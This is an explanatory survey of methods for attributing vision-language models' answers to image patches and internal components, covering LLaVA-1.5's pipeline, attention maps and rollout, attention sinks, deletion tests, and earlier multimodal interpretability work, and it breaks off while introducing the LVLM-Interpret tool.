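# Attributing the answers of vision-language models to image regions and internal components

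## How does a vision-language model get from pixels to words, and what can be attributed?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) distinguishes contrastive models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, from generative ones, such as LLaVA. A contrastive model scores how well an image and a piece of text match. A generative model takes an image and a question and generates an answer. Attribution means trying to identify which parts of the image or the network an output came from. The usual tool is the attention map, which shows where in the image the model takes information from. Most finer methods are designed to show how the model uses that information, which the map leaves out.

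It helps to follow one question through one model. In *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) asked LLaVA "What is the color of the dog?" about photographs of animals. The version here, LLaVA-1.5, dates from 2023 and is no longer strong, but researchers still study its internals because its parts are few and simple. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) chose it as their baseline for that reason in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*.

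### From the photograph to the visual tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds LLaVA-1.5 from CLIP's image encoder, a small connecting network called the projector, and the language model Vicuna. Preprocessing makes the photograph square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping the photograph to make it square, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe padding it. Anyone drawing a heat map needs to know which method was used, because the scores apply to the processed square, not the original photograph.

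The encoder cuts the square into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. A patch is the smallest unit the encoder handles, because its 196 pixels become a single vector at the first step. The vectors then go through a vision transformer with 24 layers (count from *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In each layer, every patch position can take in information from every other, so the final vector at the dog's ear also reflects the rest of the photograph.

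Next, the projector maps each of the 576 vectors separately into the space that holds Vicuna's word embeddings. The original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this with a single matrix, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, have the same length as word embeddings but don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much meaning these vectors already contain. Neo and colleagues start from earlier work in which such vectors had no readable meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. Yu and Ananiadou compared them with Vicuna's input embeddings and found a good deal of meaning in them. At the 20 positions that mattered most for the answer, the correct colour had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.455 (1 would mean it always ranked first), compared with 0.013 for a random colour. So the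 vectors already encode "brown" to some extent before the language model processes them.

### From the visual tokens to a word

Vicuna receives one sequence, the visual tokens followed by the words of the question. Each position in it has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this picture standard. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

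$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which copy information between positions, and $m$ is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Unrolled over the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, the final vector at the last position $T$ is a plain sum:

$$h_T^{32} = h_T^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{32} \left(a_T^{l} + m_T^{l}\right)$$

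The model multiplies this vector by its output matrix (the unembedding) to get a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so if "brown" has the highest logit, it is the most probable next word.

Component attribution relies on that sum. Because the output matrix is linear, one can compute how much each term raises or lowers the logit of "brown". A normalisation step complicates this by rescaling the total before the output matrix is applied, so analysts commonly hold the scale fixed at its value for the given input.

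The attention term splits further. Elhage and colleagues showed that a layer's heads work independently and that their outputs add up, and this Vicuna has 1,024 heads in all. What head $j$ in layer $l$ writes at the last position is

$$o_T^{l,j} = \sum_{p=1}^{T} \alpha_{T,p}^{l,j}\; W_O^{l,j} W_V^{l,j}\, h_p^{l-1}$$

where $\alpha_{T,p}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's reading that position $p$ gets. It comes from a matching step. The head turns the last position's vector into a query, roughly a description of what to look for, and turns every available position's vector into a key, roughly a label. The better a key fits the query, the larger the weight, and the weights sum to one. The value, $W_V h_p$, is the content that the head copies from a position, and $W_O$ converts it into the form in which the head adds it to the residual stream.

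In the dog question, the query and the keys at the dog's patches should both encode "dog", and the values at those patches should encode "brown". Yu and Ananiadou's results roughly match this. When they changed the animal in the question, the total attention on the 20 most important positions fell from 0.807 to 0.564. When they decoded the projected values at those positions, the correct colour had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.719, against 0.017 for a random colour. Where a head reads and what it moves depend on different matrices, and an attention map contains only the attention weights, which show where the head reads.

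In Vicuna, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes before the question, the question can't affect the visual tokens. The vectors at the dog's patches, for example, are the same whether the user asks about the dog or the pillow behind it. The model therefore selects the visual information relevant to the question at the text positions.

### Pooling, tiling and similarity scores

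Newer generative models mostly change the first half of this route. Gemma 3 takes a fixed 896 × 896 input and condenses it into 256 vectors (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder produces a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors, average pooling shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection maps the 256 results into the language model. Each visual token therefore represents 16 patches, a square 56 pixels on a side, and a method that traces an answer back only to the visual tokens cannot tell those patches apart. Gemma 3 also lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions inside the language model (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026), so information continues to mix across them there.

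InternVL-3.5, the other model family that Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied, merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token. It also cuts a large image into tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole. The dog appears twice in the input, in detail in the tiles and at a smaller size in the thumbnail, so a heat map has to combine two sets of scores for the same part of the dog.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 is a recent exception because, unlike the other sizes, it has no encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a single matrix multiplication projects raw 48 × 48 patches into the language model, so each visual token initially carries only its own pixels and coordinates.

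CLIP outputs a score for how well an image matches a text, rather than a next word. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space, where the model scales both vectors to length one, takes their dot product (the cosine similarity) and multiplies it by a learned constant. One can attribute the resulting score for a photograph and a text such as "a brown dog". Because CLIP's transformer encoder also has a residual stream, this score can be divided among heads and patches.

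### What a score measures

An attribution scores how much an image region or internal component contributes to a chosen output, relative to a chosen baseline, and both choices change the result. The output might be the logit of "brown", its log-probability, or the difference between the logits of "brown" and "white". A head that raises both logits equally gets credit if the output is the logit of "brown", but none if it is the difference.

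The arrangement of visual tokens can matter much more for one output than for another. Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the visual tokens before they entered the language model. LLaVA-7B still named the objects in the image as well as before (62% correct, against 58% unshuffled), but its success at giving an object's bounding box fell from 35% to 2%.

The baseline is whatever replaces the thing under study. Neo and colleagues replaced visual tokens with the average visual token over 50,000 ImageNet images. They wanted a replacement of normal length, since visual tokens are typically much longer vectors than word tokens, and an unusual input can break a model for reasons unrelated to the content removed. In other methods the baseline is implicit. Yang and colleagues trace learned features inside Gemma 3. They define a feature's attribution to a target as its activation times the strength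 of its connection to that target, which amounts to a comparison with the feature switched off.

Even with output and baseline settled, a score can measure any of three things, and the literature often runs them together.

*Routing* is where a head reads, as given by the weight $\alpha$. When Yu and Ananiadou averaged these weights over all heads for one photograph and the question about the dog, the average was higher on the pillow than on the dog.

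*Direct contribution* is what a head writes towards the answer. Yu and Ananiadou measure it as an increase in log-probability:

$$S = \log p(\text{brown} \mid h_T^{l-1} + o_T^{l,j}) - \log p(\text{brown} \mid h_T^{l-1})$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probability obtained by sending the vector $x$ directly through the output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. Replacing the head's whole output with the term for a single position gives a score for each visual token. The patches on the dog's head scored highest. The evidence that the method generally picks the right patches is limited, since the two authors judged heat maps for 200 sampled questions by eye.

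*Causal effect* is the change in the output when one removes something and runs the rest of the model. It takes the most computation of the three to measure. Testing every patch of a LLaVA image separately takes 24 × 24 + 1 = 577 runs, while the log-probability method takes one run and under two seconds on a single GPU.

A head's attention weights, its direct contribution to the answer and the effect of removing it can differ in predictable ways. A head may give a large weight to a position whose value has nothing to do with colour. It may also contribute nothing directly to "brown" but still be indispensable because a later head uses its output. Schaumlöffel and colleagues similarly found that the heads that matter for locating an object are largely different from those that matter for naming it, yet locating fails without the naming heads.

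Measurements of causal effect can understate the importance of redundant inputs. Replacing the object's tokens in both InternVL's thumbnail and its detailed tiles lowered naming accuracy by 50.1 points, but replacing them in only the thumbnail lowered it by 9.5 points, and in only the tiles by 6.6. Testing the two views only one at a time would therefore have suggested that neither mattered much.

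### Why "pixel-level" often means something coarser

Papers in this area often show heat maps at the same resolution as the image. The usual method, as *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) describes it, takes one number per visual token, arranges the numbers in the token grid, and stretches the grid to the image's resolution by bilinear interpolation. This spreads 576 numbers over 112,896 pixels for LLaVA-1.5, and 256 numbers over 802,816 pixels for Gemma 3. The smooth shading between neighbouring cells comes from interpolation and adds no information. Some other methods follow gradients back through the encoder to individual pixels, so a map described as "pixel-level" could be of either kind.

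A harder problem is whether a visual token describes its own patch. Most work assumes that it does, at least roughly. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) treats each visual token as tied to a place in the image, though it notes that the encoder processes the patches jointly. *Where To Look?* (2026) assigns every token its patch and then checks whether the tokens with the largest causal effect overlap the object's bounding box. A mismatch could mean that the model relied on the wrong region or that the encoder had moved the information.

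Neo and colleagues blanked out the tokens on a small object's own patches, 12.6 on average, and LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning the object in 33% of the descriptions that had included it. When they also blanked out the ring of neighbouring tokens, 33.4 in all, the figure rose to 72%. So a good deal of the information that identifies an object seems to be in the tokens just outside its own patches.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues got a less dramatic result. Their masks include every token that overlaps the object by even one pixel. Removing those tokens cut LLaVA-7B's naming accuracy from 58% to 19%, and also removing the surrounding ring lowered it by only another 8 points. The teams outlined objects differently, which probably explains part of the gap, and their tasks also differed. Both results are consistent with an encoder that keeps most information about an object near it and spreads some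 of it just past the object's edges.

Some tokens carry little information about their own patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2, a large image encoder, had abnormally long vectors and mostly came from plain background areas. A simple classifier could recover the position of 42% of normal tokens but only 23% of these. Yet a classifier given just one of these tokens identified aircraft types with 79% accuracy, compared with 17% for a normal token. The researchers concluded that the encoder reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

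Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, dispute this for the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA. Over 1,000 images, the average of the long-vector tokens was almost identical across images (cosine similarity above 0.99), and removing them did not harm LLaVA's performance. A vector that barely changes between images can hold little information about any of them, and the other two teams also found small or no effects from ablations in LLaVA. Darcet and colleagues' finding may well hold for DINOv2 but not carry over to LLaVA's encoder. On either account, a high heat-map score on such a token is not evidence about the patch of sky or wall underneath it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these tokens to a few neurons in the encoder and shows that correcting for them improves the match between a VLM's text and the relevant image regions.

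Ordinary tokens raise a different difficulty. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 60% of visual tokens carry meaning specific to the image, and that one of these can hold an object's identity, colour, shape and even printed text at once. A high score for a token covering the dog therefore does not show whether the model used the dog's identity, its colour or both. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that attention layers in the language model can also pass information from visual tokens to text tokens. Halfway through the network, the question's tokens may already hold some information about the dog's colour, and blanking the dog's visual tokens at that depth would not remove it.

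## What does an attention map show, and where does it mislead?

The simplest attention map uses a single head. In LLaVA-1.5, it shows the head's attention weights on the 576 visual tokens just before the model produces its answer. The model already computes these weights, so the map needs almost no extra computation.

### Combining heads and layers

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads, so each word of an answer comes with 1,024 maps. Researchers usually combine them, but in different ways. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, first average the $H$ heads within a layer:

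$$\bar{a}^{\,l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} a^{l,j}$$

They then average over the 10% of layers whose attention best matches evidence that people have marked by hand. About 100 marked examples are enough to choose these layers. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines all heads and layers and makes a separate map for each token of the answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) averages over heads and answer tokens but keeps the layers separate. Two papers can therefore publish quite different "attention maps" for the same model and question.

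Many maps are also rescaled so that the weights on the image sum to one, which hides how much attention the image received. A head that gives the image 2% of its attention can produce as vivid a map as one that gives it 80%. Liu and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5 an image token gets less attention than a text token at every depth, although the gap narrows in the later layers.

Averaging has another weakness. It counts only what a position reads directly, while information often travels in steps, from a patch to a word of the question and from there to the answer. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout (2020) tries to follow those steps. Let $\bar{A}^{l}$ be the matrix of head-averaged weights in layer $l$, with one row for each position that reads. Rollout adds the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each vector forward unchanged. It divides by two so that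 each row sums to one again, and then multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{l} + I\right), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{L}\,\tilde{A}^{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}^{1}$$

The last position's row of $R$, cut down to the visual tokens, is the map.

Suppose that in the first layer of a two-layer model, the word "dog" gives 0.8 of its attention to a patch on the dog, the patch attends only to itself, and the last position gives the patch no attention. In the second layer, the last position gives 0.5 of its attention to the word "dog" and 0.1 to the patch. After the identity step, the route through the word contributes 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and the direct route contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the patch scores 0.15. Two thirds of that score comes through the word, which a map of the second layer alone would not show.

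Rollout makes the crude assumption that attention and the residual stream matter equally in every layer, and it leaves out the MLPs. Researchers also disagree about whether multiplying is the right way to combine layers. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) tried it on maps of gradient-weighted attention for charts but preferred adding the layers because, judging by eye, the sums brought out more interesting details.

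### What the weights leave out

All of these maps omit the value vectors, the content that a head copies from each position. Suppose a head reads three patches while LLaVA answers the question about the dog's colour. Multiplying a patch's attention weight by its value's projection on the answer (how far the value, once the head has written it out, raises the logit of "brown") gives the patch's direct contribution:

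| Patch | Attention weight | Value projection on "brown" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Dog's back | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| White pillow | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The head adds 0.56 to the logit of "brown". Nearly all the support comes from the dog's back, but the wall is twice as bright as the back in the attention map. The pillow lowers the logit of "brown", but attention weights are never negative, so the map can only show the pillow as a weak source of support, however its colours are adjusted.

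The wall in this example is realistic. Language models tend to give a lot of attention to a few tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, such as the marker that opens the text. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found the same behaviour with images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain visual tokens received high attention whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup". These tokens were mostly in the background, and their positions stayed the same from word to word.

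In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these tokens have very large values in two of their vectors' 4,096 entries, numbers 1415 and 2533. The same two entries are very large in the text sinks of LLaMA-2, the underlying language model. Kang and colleagues therefore label a token a sink if either entry is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector, a rule that doesn't depend on the attention weights.

They then checked in two ways whether the sinks matter. Blocking the text tokens from reading the visual sinks barely changed the model's performance, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens lowered it significantly. They also measured the length of the vector that each visual token adds to the text positions, its attention weight times its projected value. Sinks added much less than other visual tokens despite their large weights. (Length has no sign, so this measure would still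 count the white pillow as a contributor.)

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds the same mismatch in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Visual sinks take 70% of the attention on the image at the layer where it peaks, but the vector they contribute to the heads' output is only 11% as long as the full output vector. A single text token contributes a vector 66% as long as the full output, and a map of the image omits that token.

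Sinks account for a large share of the errors when people use attention to locate objects. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) checked whether the most-attended point in COCO photographs fell on the target object. When the point from average attention missed, it landed on a sink 90–100% of the time, depending on the model. Masking the detected sinks raised the hit rate by 13 to 50 percentage points.

Deleting the brightest tokens from a map can remove the object along with the sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tested this on 100 images from V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details, by removing every image token with more than 100 times its even share of attention. In some models, 25% to 86% of the tokens above that threshold lay inside the target's box. High attention alone can't distinguish sinks from the object, so a usable filter needs something like Kang and colleagues'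 signature.

Sinks may not be the only systematic distortion. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* recorded attention on 1,800 image-question pairs in four recent models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and compared each region's share of the attention with its share of the patches. The image border received disproportionate attention. The paper presents its explanation as a complement to the earlier ones, since background tokens are often near the edge.

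### Averaging over unlike heads

Suppose that 2 of a layer's 32 heads each put half their attention on the dog, and the other 30 each put 0.3 of theirs on the same sink. The average map then has 0.03 on the dog and 0.28 on the sink. It shows nine times as much attention on the wrong place as on the dog, even though two heads put half their attention on the dog.

Attention heads in real models differ about as sharply. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) ranked LLaVA-1.5's heads by a truthfulness score computed on the underlying Vicuna model and compared the top three with the bottom three. The top heads attended to different regions depending on the question, while the bottom heads attended to positions in the image largely regardless of what the question was about. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found that only a few heads reliably locate the relevant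 object.

An average over all heads can still highlight the right region if those few heads are strong enough. In example images from *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), the average concentrated on the object that the text described. Keeping only the 20 heads that the paper ranks highest for visual retrieval preserved this pattern, and removing them largely destroyed it, so the other heads had contributed almost nothing to it.

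Kang and colleagues found the same difference when they redirected the sinks' attention. They moved 60% of it to other visual tokens, but only in heads that already gave most of their image attention to non-sink tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the general benchmark MM-Vet rose from 31.1 to 33.7. When they made the same change in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. The model needs whatever the other heads do, and a map of their attention to the image doesn't show what that is.

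### Mixing between patches

Even with the right heads and no sinks, a map assigns each weight to the grid square that the token came from, although the encoder has already spread some information past the edges of objects. A bright square beside a dog may therefore mean that the model is correctly using information about the dog. The language model mixes the information further, because later visual tokens in LLaVA can attend to earlier ones. By layer 20, the vector that receives a weight can include information from other squares.

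Liu and colleagues found isolated bright patches in their maps, far from the evidence. They suspect these appear because the encoder gives similar vectors to patches with similar textures or edges, but they did not test this explanation. When a patch scores more than ten times its highest-scoring neighbour, they replace its score with the average of its neighbours' scores. An attention sink would also appear as an isolated bright patch in an irrelevant place, so the filter may help by removing sinks instead.

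### The earlier dispute over text models

Researchers working on text had already debated whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention distributions can yield the same prediction, which makes it hard to call any one of them the reason for it. According to the summary in *AnswerMap* (2026), Serrano and Smith found in the same year that attention is only a noisy predictor of an input's importance. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one requires of an explanation.

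The example of the three patches shows why both sides had a point, since how much the attention weights matter depends on the values. If each patch had a value projection of 0.5, every division of attention among them would add 0.5 to the logit of "brown", so the weights would explain nothing about the choice of that word. With the values in the table, moving the attention from the dog's back to the wall would remove nearly all of the head's contribution.

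Three claims about attention in vision-language models need different evidence: that the model uses what it attends to, that attention locates the evidence for an answer, and that attention predicts whether the answer is correct.

### Does the model use what it attends to?

Models appear to use the image patches they attend to at least some of the time. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They give no figure for Qwen2-VL, the third model in the study. More importantly, they didn't include a control that masks a random 30% of patches. Masking that much of an image should lower accuracy somewhat whichever patches are chosen, so the drop alone can't establish that the attended patches matter more than others.

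*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) uses random masking as a control. Its system, built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, answered 83.8% of V\* questions correctly with no masking, 77.7% with random regions masked, and 36.5% with the same number of attended regions masked.

This is the best result for attention in this literature, but it comes from an unusual kind of attention. Zhu and colleagues added a separate module, a visual grounder, to extract the image information needed at each step of the reasoning. During training they rewarded it for matching an attention map from another strong vision-language model. The maps come from that module, and the ordinary attention heads of Qwen3-VL might do much worse. The questions in V\* are also about small objects, so masking any accurate outline of the right object would ruin the answers, even an outline drawn by a person. The experiment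 shows convincingly that the grounder finds the evidence, but it is weaker proof that the model used the grounder's attention to produce its answer.

Ordinary attention also does well on some tests. Hutchinson and colleagues report that their maps, which combine all heads and layers, pass a deletion test on questions about charts and other data visualisations. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring regions and measures how the output changes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight attribution methods, including rollout, on deletion and on insertion, which restores the highest-scoring regions first. On a benchmark of visual puzzles, rollout had the best insertion score, 0.622, just ahead of the paper's own method at 0.617. Rollout was behind that method on the other two benchmarks but still competitive, even though it ignores the values.

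Attention did worse in *AnswerMap*, which used it as a baseline on Qwen3-VL-4B. Deleting the most-attended eighth of the image changed 18.8% of correct answers about text in photographs, compared with 8.2% for a random eighth. On the general question set GQA, attention did no better than random deletion.

*AnswerMap* cites Song, Wang and colleagues' *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) for the finding that faithfulness varies from input to input, so a single verdict on attention maps may not hold for all inputs. Often no attended region is necessary on its own. Redundancy would produce that pattern, just as it hid the importance of InternVL's two views of an object. A deletion test would then mark the map as unfaithful even though it had correctly shown the regions the model used. Benchmark averages mix such cases with ones in which a single region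 determines the answer, which may partly explain why the published results disagree.

### Does attention locate the evidence?

Liu and colleagues used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have marked the image region needed to answer each question. They compared attention on tokens inside and outside that region, layer by layer, in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly, while deeper layers, roughly 16 to 26 in their LLaVA examples, concentrated on small areas that matched the evidence.

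*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that attention in the deep layers favoured the evidence even when the answer was wrong. In some cases the model refused to answer although its deep layers were attending to the relevant text in the picture. In another case it supplied the phrase "nano receiver" for a Logitech product, probably because the words often occur together in training data.

This need not contradict *Bits, Not Boxes*, in which the most-attended point often landed on a sink, because the two measurements differ. Evidence tokens can get more attention than other tokens on average even when one background token gets more than any of them. Liu and colleagues also used marked examples to help select the layers for their method, and their filter removes isolated bright patches. Attention locates evidence fairly well after these steps, but often does so poorly without them.

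The maps are good enough to be useful in practice. *Seeing but Not Believing* (ICLR 2026 poster) describes highlighting the attended region in the image before giving the image back to the model. This consistently improved accuracy in all four model families without any training, which suggests that the models had not already extracted everything they needed from those regions.

However, the attention weights show only that some heads read from the right positions, not that they copied the needed detail, so "seeing" overstates what the weights show. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors override the image, or that the model makes poor use of the evidence, as language models sometimes do with retrieved documents. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on earlier literature and not on a test of these cases.

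*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes the same split in models that write out their reasoning. Sometimes the model attends to the correct region, but its text gives the object the wrong attribute. At other times the model barely attends to the relevant region and seems to guess. An attention map can help tell these two failures apart, which is a more modest and better supported use than explaining an answer.

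### Does attention predict whether the answer is correct?

People often treat a sharply focused map as a sign that an answer can be trusted. Mann and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They described the shape of each map with two numbers. The first is its entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated and high when it is spread out:

$$H_s = -\sum_{s} m_s \log m_s$$

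Here $m_s$ is patch $s$'s share of the attention. For the second measure, they kept the patches that held the top 30% of the attention and counted the separate clusters beyond the first, so a single cluster scores zero.

Neither number correlated with correctness across 3,090 pooled items. The correlation was 0.001 for the extra clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). Even when the analysis included only the heads that contributed most to the logits, attention features explained at most 8% of the variation.

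Two numbers may be too few to describe a map, so Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the full LLaVA maps from all 32 layers (18,432 values per answer), with labels marking whether each answer was correct. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, it reached 0.725. A similar predictor, or probe, that used a single hidden state from LLaVA's best layer reached 0.956.

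Attention contains some information about correctness, but much less than the hidden states do, at least in LLaVA. The comparison is less one-sided than in the headline figures, because PaliGemma's best hidden-state probe reached only 0.738, and a plain linear probe on LLaVA's last hidden state reached 0.620, below the attention network. The three models' confidence in their answers was also a weak signal, at 0.53 to 0.55, hardly better than chance.

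The correlations are near zero partly because attention can be focused when the answer is wrong and scattered when it is right. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures that Mann and colleagues examined, attention was tightly focused on the correct object, as when the model attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair. In about 22% of the correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly on questions like "Is this a rainy day?", for which the whole scene is the evidence. Scattered attention is therefore a warning sign only for some types of question.

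PaliGemma's answer to "Is the dog wearing a collar?" shows that a model can go wrong after attending to the relevant region. The photograph contains a dog with a red collar, but the model answered "No" with a probability of 0.546. Its attention focused only on the dog, with entropy among the lowest 15%. Mann and colleagues used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate vector through the output layer to see which words it favours. They found that support for "Yes" rose over the first ten layers, but that this gain was lost by layer 14. The attention map did not show this reversal. Attention maps also leave out the MLPs, which account for much of the difference between a correct answer and its alternatives. The MLPs supplied between 48% and 82% of the update at the layer where visual information had its peak effect.

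The companion paper *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same main numbers from the same models and data, so it adds no independent support. It acknowledges that earlier work had already shown attention can be unfaithful, and it claims novelty only for the hidden-state probes and the comparison across model families and layers.

The study's main limitation is that its two measures, entropy and cluster count, describe the shape of a map but not where its attention falls. A map focused tightly on a sink scores as well as one focused tightly on the dog. The near-zero correlations are therefore strong evidence against trusting an answer because its map looks sharp, but much weaker evidence against a more careful test that removes the sinks, selects the heads that follow the question and checks whether attention falls on the right object. All three models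 are also small and fairly old, and Mann and colleagues warn that attention may be more closely tied to correctness in larger ones.

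## What did earlier interpretability work on multimodal models look at?

Researchers studied attention, hidden vectors and single neurons in multimodal models well before LLaVA. Until early 2025, though, most causal experiments tested whole layers or large groups of tokens, and most work on individual attention heads only described their attention patterns.

### Probes and attention in fusion models

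VisualBERT and LXMERT, both fusion models from 2019, let image regions and words attend to each other inside the network, whereas CLIP encodes images and text separately and compares them only at the end. Researchers often studied fusion models with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's hidden vectors. There have been probes for verbs, shapes and sizes, and Cao and colleagues (2020) identified attention heads that specialise in linking images and text, as Aflalo, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *VL-InterpreT*.

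Probing requires new labelled data and a new classifier for each property. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that a vector contains information about the property, which the model may never use.

The tool VL-InterpreT displays the attention weights of every head. Aflalo and colleagues tried it on KD-VLP, a fusion model, with multiple-choice questions about film scenes. For each head, they computed the rank correlation between the attention for a word naming a person and that person's outline in the image. The correlation averaged below 0.1 in early layers and above 0.5 in middle and later layers, and it was especially high for head 9 in layer 8.

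So there was evidence about single heads in 2022, but only about where they read.

### How much the image and the text count

Other researchers asked whether these models used the image at all. A model can answer "two" to every "how many" question because that was the most common answer in training. Researchers usually tested for this by removing or swapping the image or the text and measuring how far accuracy fell. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) reports that this method led to opposite conclusions. In 2021, Gat and colleagues found that the text mattered more, while Stella Frank and colleagues found that the image did. The two studies had only one model in common, LXMERT.

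Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a model sees a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat and correctly reports a mismatch. It will still report a mismatch if the picture is deleted. Because its accuracy hasn't changed, the picture appears unimportant, even though the model may have relied on it.

Parcalabescu and Frank used Shapley values instead, which measure changes in the model's output whether or not the output is correct. The Shapley value $\phi_j$ of a word or image region is the average change in the output when one adds it to the input, taken over the possible sets of other words and regions already there. The number of sets doubles with every extra word or region, so they sampled some of them. They then added up the absolute values for the text and for the image:

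$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}, \qquad \Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|, \quad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|$$

If two words have values of 0.3 and −0.1 and two image regions have values of 0.5 and −0.1, the absolute values add up to 0.4 for the text and 0.6 for the image, so the text's share is 40%.

MM-SHAP measured how much six models relied on the image and the text. CLIP used both about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and the ALBEF models relied more on the text. These differences between models may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about which modality models neglect.

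The measure maps the image coarsely, since most examples had only 16 image regions. The method removed a region by setting its pixels to zero, which may itself disrupt a model's predictions. It also takes absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a region supported the answer or counted against it. Because it treats the network as a black box, it doesn't score internal components.

### Neurons that respond to a concept

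Goh and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in CLIP. The best-known example in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* is neuron 244, in the second-to-last layer of a CLIP image encoder built on a ResNet, a convolutional network. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". A person-detecting neuron in the older Inception v1 network, by contrast, responds to faces but not significantly to drawings of faces. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares the CLIP neuron to the "Halle Berry" neuron, a biological neuron that responds to pictures of the actress and to her written name.

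Goh and colleagues also showed that writing a word on an object could make CLIP misclassify it. This is consistent with neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one neuron. A list of the images that activate neuron 244 also can't show how much the neuron adds to CLIP's score for a particular image and caption. Later work studied generative models. Lin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Schwettmann and colleagues found neurons that turn visual representations into concepts in words. Schwettmann and colleagues also found that switching such neurons off changed the model's image captions.

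### Three explanations in one tool

As models like LLaVA spread, several of VL-InterpreT's developers built a similar tool for them, *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024). It combines raw attention maps, relevancy maps (which trace an output back through the layers to the input) and a "causal" explanation.

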